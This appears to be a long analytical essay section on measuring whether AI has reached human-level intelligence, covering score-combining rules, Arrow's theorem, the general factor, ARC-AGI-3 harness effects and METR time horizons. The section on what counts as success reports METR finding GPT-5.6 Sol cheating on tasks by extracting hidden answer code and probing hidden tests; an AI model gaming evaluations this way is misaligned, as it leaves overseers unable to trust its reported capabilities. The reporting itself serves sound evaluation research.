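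Whole jobs are a better test of usefulness than separate tasks, but they can set the standard for intelligence too high. No individual can do every job, and most adults would fail at most jobs if they had to start tomorrow. But nearly all of them can learn an ordinary job in a few weeks or months and then keep improving. A fair comparison would give the machine the same chance to learn and wouldn't expect it to work in every profession at once. It would also test whether the machine remembers what it learned, which most sets of separate tasks don't.

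### Whether physical and social tasks belong

Mollick's definition excludes physical work and dealing with people, and Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of their bet. The case for excluding physical tasks is that intelligence belongs to the mind. Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent, and a weak robot arm does not make the AI controlling it less intelligent. A test that includes physical tasks may end up measuring the robot's motors and batteries instead of the AI's intelligence.

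The case for including them is that they are harder for machines than many tasks considered intellectual. *Human ≠ AGI* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined human abilities as a landscape slowly being flooded by computing power. Arithmetic and memorisation were in the lowlands, chess and proving theorems were in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the highest peaks. Moravec thought that people are good at what has long mattered for survival. If he was right, leaving out the peaks removes the tasks on which people have the greatest advantage, which makes it much easier to answer yes.

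The events of 2026 fit his picture fairly well. AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, but LeCun said in November that still no robot came close to an eight-year-old at physical tasks. Social interaction is a less clear case. GPT-4.5 managed a few minutes of small talk, which takes social skill, but calming an angry customer or working with the same team for a year takes much more.

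Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that cognitive and physical intelligence separate cleanly. Before moving an arm to clear a kitchen table, for example, a person has to recognise which plates are finished with, judge how firmly to hold a wet glass, and decide what to do about a half-full bowl.

Letting a person control a machine can sometimes show whether its body or its software is limiting it. If someone steering a household robot by remote control can clear the table but the robot's own software can't, the body is good enough and the software falls short in perception, planning or control. If the person fails too, the body may be the problem. This test is fair to Hawking because it doesn't count the limits of a body against the mind that directs it. The same reasoning applies to LeCun's example of driving. A human driver and a driving program can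 use the same car, so any difference in how well they drive comes mainly from what they perceive and decide.

Driverless taxis show that software can already do much of what human drivers do, but they are evidence of human-level intelligence only if the abilities of different AI systems can be counted together. They also operate only in areas chosen by the companies that run them, while a person with a licence can hire a car and drive it in an unfamiliar country.

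## How strengths and weaknesses are combined into one level

A list of abilities doesn't show whether a person or a language model is ahead overall, because each is better at something. Claude supplied crucial steps in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a language model does not automatically keep what it learns from one conversation to the next. An adult who has never proved a theorem can remember on Friday what a colleague said on Monday.

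Comparing an AI with a person would be easy if one were at least as good as the other on every ability and better on some. It would then be ahead overall however the abilities were weighted, and economists would say it dominates the other. But few comparisons can be decided this way. A person doesn't even dominate a pocket calculator, which is faster and more accurate at arithmetic. People still rank the person far higher, because they think everything else a person can do more than makes up for slow arithmetic. They are using a combining rule, a way of turning a profile of scores into one overall level, though they rarely state it.

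### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) states such a rule openly. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Marcus is a co-author, as is Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities that the definition is based on.

That theory, known as the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, came out of a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten broad abilities from it, leaving out physical abilities such as movement and touch. Each of the ten makes up a tenth of the total score, and a total of 100 per cent counts as AGI.

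Their scores for two OpenAI models, as percentages of full marks on each ability, were as follows.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40 | 40 |
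| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | **27** | **57** |

Working memory is the information a system can keep available while it works on a task. GPT-5's was good for text but poor for images and sound. Both models lost marks on memory retrieval because they often stated falsehoods with confidence. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, attribute most of the rise from 27 to 57 to better mathematics, the ability to handle images and sound, and a larger context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition.

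These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, used the same scores. At least one of GPT-5's marks is probably too low for current systems. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, the part of the reasoning score that tests whether a system can work out an unstated rule from feedback on its guesses, but Astra managed a very similar task on ARC-AGI-3. The zero for storing memories may have stayed accurate for longer, since Hassabis still listed continual learning as unsolved in April.

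Each ability's score is capped at full marks. GPT-5 already had the maximum for mathematics, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score. The cap stops one enormous strength from hiding several weaknesses. It also means that the average can reach 100 only if every ability does. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore reads the definition as requiring parity in every ability, and by that standard GPT-5 fails under any sensible rule for combining the scores.

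The choice of rule for combining scores matters when the total is below 100. A system could reach 95 with full marks on nine abilities and only half marks for storing memories. Khoja estimates a 50 per cent chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95 by the end of 2028.

### The same scores under different rules

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean. GPT-5's ten scores add up to 570, so its overall score is 57. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. It equals the arithmetic mean when all the scores are the same, but it is lower when the scores differ, and a single zero makes it zero. A third rule takes the lowest score as the overall level, on the principle that the weakest ability limits the whole system.

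The table below applies these rules to GPT-4, GPT-5 and two hypothetical systems. One is GPT-5 with its score for storing memories raised from 0 to 30, a change that Fares Fourati, a researcher at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, also tried. The other scores 50 on everything.

| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with 30 for storing memories | 60 | 54 | 30 |
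| 50 on every ability | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the pass mark were 55, GPT-5 would pass on the arithmetic mean but fail on the other two rules. It also ranks above the even system on the arithmetic mean but below it on the other two. A modest improvement in memory raises the arithmetic mean by only 3 points but the geometric mean from 0 to 54.

The two stricter rules give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero, although GPT-5 is better on seven abilities and equal on the other three. Because the rules don't reflect such a large improvement, they are poor measures of progress, even if they correctly place both systems below the human level.

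Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these rules as settings of a single formula, the generalised mean:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities, and p controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. With p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5.

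Fourati also replaces the zeros with a tiny positive number, which is why he reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 and not 0. (He starts from an arithmetic mean of 58, slightly above the 57 in the table.) The result depends heavily on the size of that number. Giving GPT-5 a millionth of full marks for storing memories makes its geometric mean about 15, while giving it a hundredth makes it 39. No test could tell a millionth of an adult's memory from a hundredth, so the 16 reflects Fourati's choice of number more than GPT-5's abilities. His overall score of 24 has the same problem.

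Fourati supports the figure of 24 per cent by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, much closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of an adult's abilities are different quantities, and easier puzzles would have given a different match.

#### How the abilities are divided

The results also depend on what counts as one ability. In McGrew's list of human abilities, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces, storing and retrieving long-term memories is a single ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two. Joining the two again would turn GPT-5's scores of 0 and 40 into a single score of 20, without any improvement in its memory. Its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 61, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54 and its lowest score from 0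 to 20.

Dividing the abilities more finely lowers the geometric mean. GPT-5's score of 70 for reasoning is an average of five parts, including the zero for adaptation. Fourati calculates that their unweighted geometric mean would be about 5. The arithmetic mean is less sensitive to such changes, but it depends on the weights. If storing memories counted for a fifth of the total instead of a tenth, and the other weights shrank in proportion, GPT-5 would score 51.

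#### When one ability can make up for another

Whether to average a system's scores or use the lowest depends partly on whether its strengths can make up for its weaknesses in practice. Khoja and Hiscott describe how models use their large context windows to imitate long-term memory. A model can hold a whole conversation in its context window, so it seems to remember what the user said an hour ago, but this stops being practical over weeks or months. An average is therefore reasonable for an afternoon's task, while the lowest score is a better guide for a year in the same job, when the context window can't make up for the missing memory. Khoja and Hiscott themselves say that a system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link", which fits poorly with a definition that averages scores.

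Abilities also overlap. Top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, when they get the puzzles as text instead of pictures. Poor vision therefore lowers a model's reasoning score as well as its vision score, so an average counts the same weakness twice.

A simpler objection to the lowest-score rule is that it would put a deaf professor near zero, because she would lose most of the marks for auditory processing. Nobody would conclude that she lacks human-level intelligence. The rule is defensible only if every ability it counts is necessary for general intelligence, and much of the disagreement between the yes and no sides is about which abilities those are.

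#### Reporting the profile without a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, proposes scoring a system separately on ten faculties, without calculating a total. The faculties include attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). A large and varied sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions, and the system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. So far the group has published only imaginary profiles, and it says that good tests are lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

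A profile of this kind is more informative than a total, but a reader who wants a yes or no still has to combine the ten results. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses, and that one above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample. The second description is true of each faculty separately, but very few people would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one adult in a thousand would be. Because they are related, the true share is higher, but it is almost certainly well below half.

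Being above the median in every faculty is too strict a test of human-level intelligence, because most adults would fail it. A fairer test would set a minimum for each faculty that nearly all adults reach. Researchers could set these minimums only after testing people on all the faculties. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier attempts to measure AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance.

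### Arrow's theorem and the word "intelligent"

No mathematical argument can pick out the one correct rule, and there is a well-known proof that some reasonable-looking demands on a rule can't all be met. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved this about combining the preferences of many people into one ranking for society. D’Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply his theorem to words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent", whose use depends on several dimensions at once. The dimensions take the place of the voters. Applied to intelligence, Arrow's conditions are these:

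1. The rule uses only the order of the systems on each ability, not how far apart they are.
2. The overall ranking has no gaps and no circles. Any two systems are comparable, and if A is at least as intelligent as B, and B as C, then A is at least as intelligent as C.
3. The rule gives a ranking for every possible combination of results.
4. A system that is ahead on every ability is ahead overall.
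5. The overall order of two systems depends only on their own results, not on those of a third.
6. No single ability always decides the order.

Arrow's theorem implies that no rule meets all six conditions if there are at least two abilities and at least three systems or people to compare.

Ranking systems by which one does better on most abilities is a natural rule, but it can produce a circle. Suppose three systems rank, from best to worst, A, B, C in mathematics, B, C, A in memory, and C, A, B in conversation. A beats B in mathematics and conversation, B beats C in mathematics and memory, and C beats A in memory and conversation. By this rule, A is more intelligent than B, B is more intelligent than C, and C is more intelligent than A.

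#### Ways out of the theorem

If all six conditions applied to the word "intelligent", nobody could sensibly call one thing more intelligent than another overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible because people use such words without trouble, so they conclude that at least one condition does not hold.

One option is to accept circles, as a few philosophers do for "better than", but most think such comparisons can't be circular. Another is to accept gaps, so that a system is at least as intelligent as another only if it is at least as good on every ability. Neither current AI nor an ordinary adult would then be at least as intelligent as the other, which would rule out a plain yes. But this rule leaves far too many gaps, since it would also make a person and a pocket calculator incomparable. A better version would allow gaps only where the results are close to balanced.

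One could also drop the requirement that the rule work for every combination of results. D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that few people may have both extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning, so a rule for people might not need to cover that case. But a rule for AI has to handle such uneven results, because GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and none for visual reasoning. Even for people, dropping the requirement may not help, because similar theorems hold for a narrower range of combinations.

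The most promising way around the theorem is to let the rule use how much systems differ on each ability, as well as their order. If it makes sense to say that one system's lead in mathematics is as large as another's lead in memory, a weighted sum meets all the other conditions. If each ability instead has a true zero but the abilities share no common unit, the rule can raise each score to a power that reflects the ability's importance and multiply the results. The choice of units doesn't affect the order, because doubling every system's memory score multiplies every product by the same factor. The arithmetic mean, which is a weighted sum with equal weights, and the geometric mean, which gives the same order as a product with equal powers, are therefore legitimate ways around the theorem. Legg and Hutter's measure, a weighted sum of rewards, is another.

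Because the meaning of "intelligent" doesn't fix how much weight each ability gets, D'Ambrosio and Hedden think many rules for combining strengths and weaknesses will usually be admissible at once. On their view, both "intelligent" and "more intelligent than" are therefore vague.

The linguist Galit Sassoon has proposed a different rule for "intelligent", counting the dimensions on which someone reaches a threshold. Marcus and Brundage's bet works like this, since it requires success on eight of ten tasks. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that counting gives the wrong comparisons, because two systems can reach the same number of thresholds even if one is better on every dimension. The objection matters less for a yes-or-no question, because answering one requires a threshold anyway.

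*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem by comparing systems across infinitely many environments. Each environment counts as a vote for the system that earns more reward in it. With infinitely many environments, there are rules for combining the votes that satisfy Arrow's other conditions without letting one environment decide every comparison. But these rules can only be proved to exist, not written down, so the method doesn't help someone judge a model from ten test scores.

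#### What follows for human-level intelligence

The theorem shows that orders alone are not enough, so anyone who claims that a jagged system has reached the human level needs a rule for weighing a lead on one ability against a deficit on another. It does not show that "human-level intelligence" is meaningless. Nor does it make all such rules equally good, since a rule still has to put people above calculators.

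The theorem also allows definite answers where all the admissible rules agree. GPT-4's profile, for example, plainly fell short, with an average of 27 and four zeros. The choice of rule matters for systems that are far above most adults on some abilities and far below them on others, as current models appear to be.

#### Different kinds of scale

Using amounts is also difficult because researchers can't measure all abilities in the same way. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as a judge's ranking of ten essays. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful. In Celsius, for example, the gap between 10 and 20 degrees equals the gap between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10 because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as reaction time, has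 a true zero, so one value can be twice another.

Intelligence plausibly involves all three types of scale. Reaction times form a ratio scale, some test scores may form an interval scale, and judgements of writing quality may give only an order. A theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya seems to show that no acceptable rule can combine such a mixture. Treating every ability as a ranking would lose information and bring back Arrow's problem. One could also turn the rankings into numbers, for instance by giving each essay a point for every essay it beats, but those points would depend arbitrarily on which essays were included.

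Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies on too strict a view of what measurement allows. A change of units shows why one might object. Suppose a rule gives one point for every 100 words a system reads per minute. If researchers start to record reading speed in words per second, they have to change the number in the rule, but every system still gets the same points. It would be odd to reject the rule because its number had to change with the units.

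If the reply is right, combining different kinds of scale is possible in principle. Hedden and Nebel don't recommend a method, and suspect that no single one suits every concept. A defender of a total score for AI still has to explain why 10 points for mathematics are worth the same as 10 points for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues give the ten abilities equal weight to favour breadth. That is a reason to include all ten, but it hardly shows that they matter equally.

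### Whether one factor lies behind the scores

All this assumes that the abilities are separate and need a rule to combine them, which may not be true of people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general factor, *g*, to explain this. If the tests are all imperfect measurements of one underlying ability, the pattern of scores indicates how much weight each test should have, which leaves much less room for disagreement about the weights.

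The evidence for *g* in people is strong. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores. Estimates of *g* from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the choice of tests makes little difference to how people rank.

Krakauer separates this statistical regularity from the claim that *g* is a real capacity that causes people to do well. A price index summarises the cost of living without causing any price to rise, and *g* could be a similar summary. Some psychologists think that test scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of many small skills, or because developing one ability helps people develop others. Even if *g* is only a summary, it can be useful because it predicts how well people do at school and at work.

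#### The general factor in language models

Researchers have looked for a similar factor in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. An early study of 29 models found a moderate average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer's figure is 90 per cent, for 19 models on five benchmarks. With so few models, chance correlations would typically have given the first factor roughly a third of the variance even if the five benchmarks had been unrelated.

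Models appear to have a stronger general factor than people do, partly because the comparison includes both old and new models. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size and vocabulary are closely correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, a later model usually beats an earlier one at everything, which produces correlations even between unrelated abilities. Krakauer adds that models learn from much the same text and that companies train them with the benchmarks in mind.

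The choice of benchmarks is another likely cause. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets the 75 per cent partly as a warning that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. Ilić and Gignac thought their factor reflected achievement, meaning what the models had learned. Krakauer says the pair found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

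The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop in the share of variance that the first factor accounted for on four benchmarks, from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer links the drop to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and improved more at some tasks than at others. If this is right, models are becoming more specialised and a single number now describes them less well. But the earlier figure comes from eight models and the later one from four. With four models, the first factor must account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random, and Krakauer accepts that the samples are too small for firm conclusions.

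#### Why the factor doesn't supply a human level

A general factor ranks the models in a study but does not show where human level would fall in that ranking. Krakauer scores his 19 models on a scale where the top model gets 100, which means only that no other model in the sample did better. Placing people on the same scale would require evidence that the tests measure the same thing in people and in models. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) requires separate evidence of this kind even for comparisons between different families of models. It also warns that a link between a test and a factor is a statistical association, not an internal mechanism.

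Factor analysis also works only on differences between models. If every model scores zero on an ability, that ability has no effect on the factor. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for storing long-term memories. A study could therefore find that one factor explains nearly all the differences between such models, even if none of them could store long-term memories.

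## What help, time and error rate the comparison allows

In September 2026 OpenAI's president suggested that AGI had arrived, perhaps with GPT-6 Astra, and within days the company announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations. But according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI credited the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, and used Astra only to formalise and verify it. The proof therefore can't count as an achievement of Astra's in deciding whether Astra is AGI.

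Several AI programs count as one system only if something other than a person coordinates them. Suppose one program finds proofs, a second plays unfamiliar games and a third drives a taxi. If a person has to decide which program gets each problem and carry results between them, that person supplies part of the intelligence. If a fourth program does this instead, the four together could fairly count as one system.

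It is also a mistake to count too little as part of the AI system being tested. A language model can't press a key or open a file without a harness, the software that connects it to a computer, so people disagree about how much the harness should be allowed to do. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a test result can depend on that choice.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge is of little use. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

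The score depends on whether a system completes a level and how many actions it takes. An action is a move that the game registers, so reasoning doesn't count, however long it takes. For each completed level, the scorer divides the human number of actions by the system's number and squares the result. If the human figure is 10 actions, a system that also takes 10 scores 100 per cent, one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight, with the fifth counting five times as much as the first. The total score is the average over all the games.

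Squaring gives inefficient play a very low score. When the benchmark came out in March, The Decoder pointed out that the scores of people and machines were not then on the same scale. The best model scored 0.5 per cent, while the 100 per cent for people meant only that some people had finished every game.

### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it includes in its replies, but discards its private reasoning after each move. The other, called the Provider Adapter, keeps that reasoning and summarises the conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on the 55 semi-private games, which it keeps hidden from the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, in per cent:

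| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. In the standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. Perhaps without private reasoning it wrote more of its thinking into its replies, where it was preserved.

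The adapter had a similar effect on Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent once it could keep its reasoning and summarise long conversations. Without those settings, Sol had to work out the game from scratch at every move.

With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, a very large improvement. Many reports of Astra's launch instead compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with the 99.9 per cent Astra scored under a different setup, as though the model alone had made the difference.

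OpenAI's choice of figure also favoured Astra slightly. According to Live Science, a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6 per cent, but the published page gave 99.9. These match the table's scores at maximum and high effort respectively. In a footnote to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says it reports the best score at any level of effort. A person tested once can't choose the best of several scores, although here the choice added only about one point.

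### Which harness is fairer

The adapter is fairer for comparing the model with ordinary adults, because a model in the standard harness is like a player who forgets all thoughts after each move and has to start again from a notebook. The adapter also resembles how people use the model, since OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products.

The adapter doesn't make the conditions equal. Testers had no scratch pad and had to remember everything, while a model can keep an exact record of earlier positions. Testers were asked to stop after about 20 minutes, but the score doesn't depend on how long a model thinks. Astra's best run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 a game. A tester cost about $13 a game, plus $5 for each game solved. Someone who thinks human-level intelligence has to work within a human budget of time or money could reasonably discount the result.

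ARC Prize now publishes both scores because it thinks the two harnesses measure different things. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That is a demanding requirement, since a person who lost all memory of their reasoning between moves would probably struggle too.

Other harnesses give help that no tester had. Researchers at Duke University built one while studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of a fourth game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on a fifth game the model scored 0 with or without it. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that such a harness can contain its designers' insight into particular games, which may not carry over to others. The fifth game was also unusually hard for people, so the model's score there is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems.

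The difference between the Duke harness and the adapter suggests a workable rule. A comparison can allow help that is the same for every task, such as memory, because people use their own memory in every task. It should exclude advice from someone who has studied the test, unless the people taking the test get the same advice.

### How well people do

Like the human score on ARC-AGI-2, the claim that people solve every game does not describe a typical player. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished. In the data ARC Prize has released for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42 per cent. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest.

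OpenAI estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but 48 is plausible given how many attempts failed and that players get credit for the levels they complete before they stop. By this estimate, Sol's 38.3 per cent was somewhat below the average tester's score on the same games.

Astra's comparison is less direct because its scores come from the semi-private games. The evidence conflicts on which set is harder. The foundation described the hidden games as harder in its paper, but its later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol did worse on the semi-private games. Still, the gap between 48 and 99.9 is too large for a difference in difficulty to reverse the order.

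The efficiency measure also favours people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the human figure for each level at the median among those who completed it. If ten of thirteen players never get through a hard level, the median comes from the three good players who did. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels. On those levels it was therefore more efficient than the typical successful player, which is a higher standard than the average adult.

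For these games, with memory allowed, the answer is a clear yes. But ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound. Work that lasts hours or days is rarely closed and rule-bound, and other researchers have tried to measure it directly.

### METR's time horizon

The testing organisation METR measures the length of task an AI system can complete, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the four steps of the method.

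1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark automatically.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. For some tasks METR has to use estimates.
3. It runs the AI system six times on each task.
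4. It fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. Systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR timed professionals who, like new recruits, had never seen the projects before. An employee who knew the project would often be faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours.

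#### The effect of the success rate

Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate and about 3 hours at 80 per cent. The model and the tasks were the same, so whether Mythos can do a day's programming depends on how often it has to succeed.

The shape of METR's curve shows how quickly the horizon shrinks. If *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

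P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a 50 per cent horizon of exactly 16 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours, *b* is about 0.83. The same curve then gives these horizons:

| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 95% | about 27 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

The figures in the last two rows are extrapolated from the curve, not measured by METR. METR declines to publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. If errors made 2 per cent of the tasks impossible, even a perfect system could not reach 99 per cent.

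A more specific reason to distrust those rows is that the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so it treats every tenfold increase in task length as an equal step in difficulty (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Shortening tasks within the 2-to-30-minute range may also do little to make a system more reliable.

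A 50 per cent success rate in METR's results is an average across tasks, not an even chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group, because GPT-5 could do those tasks but not reliably.

#### Written reasoning as help

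Models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, much as people do long sums on paper, so a comparison with people who may use paper should let the model write too. *Think Fast*, an earlier study, measured what models can do without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* repeats its tests on Astra ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning) and puts the 50 per cent horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks differ from METR's, so the gap between this figure and Mythos's 16 hours doesn't show how much writing helps.

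### What counts as success

In June METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and got three very different values. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness.

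| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as success is clearly wrong for a comparison with people, since a job applicant would get no credit for copying the answer key. But counting it as failure may underestimate Sol, which might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Leaving those attempts out left METR with no results on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR regards none of the three resulting values as a robust measurement. Based on other evidence, it thought Sol was not far ahead of the best models of the time. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR said it had not changed its conclusions as a result.

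METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable even without cheating, because it has too few long tasks, though it has since tried to add more. METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests include longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The earlier time horizons therefore probably provide little evidence about work whose quality only an expert can judge.

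### How much people still help with research

Research is a good test of a model's independence because nobody can specify all the steps beforehand. A model can write thousands of lines of code and still need someone to notice that it is answering the wrong question. If a person catches that mistake, the person and the model produced the result together.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how staff use AI to develop more AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the company made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace, and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. But human researchers stayed in control and used the models mainly as research assistants. METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous work would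 soon play a larger role.

In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. The estimate is much larger than the doubling of overall progress. Both figures could be right if the models greatly speed up some parts of the work while other parts, such as waiting for experiments to finish, take as long as before. Neither figure measures what the models would achieve without the staff. These models are also unreleased, so the figures are not evidence about any Claude that the public can use.

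OpenAI's internal data suggests slower progress on real work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the length of research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete at an 80 per cent success rate with forecasts based on METR's chart. Between June and October, that length grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam attributes this to real work being messier than benchmark tasks, which a program must be able to mark. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

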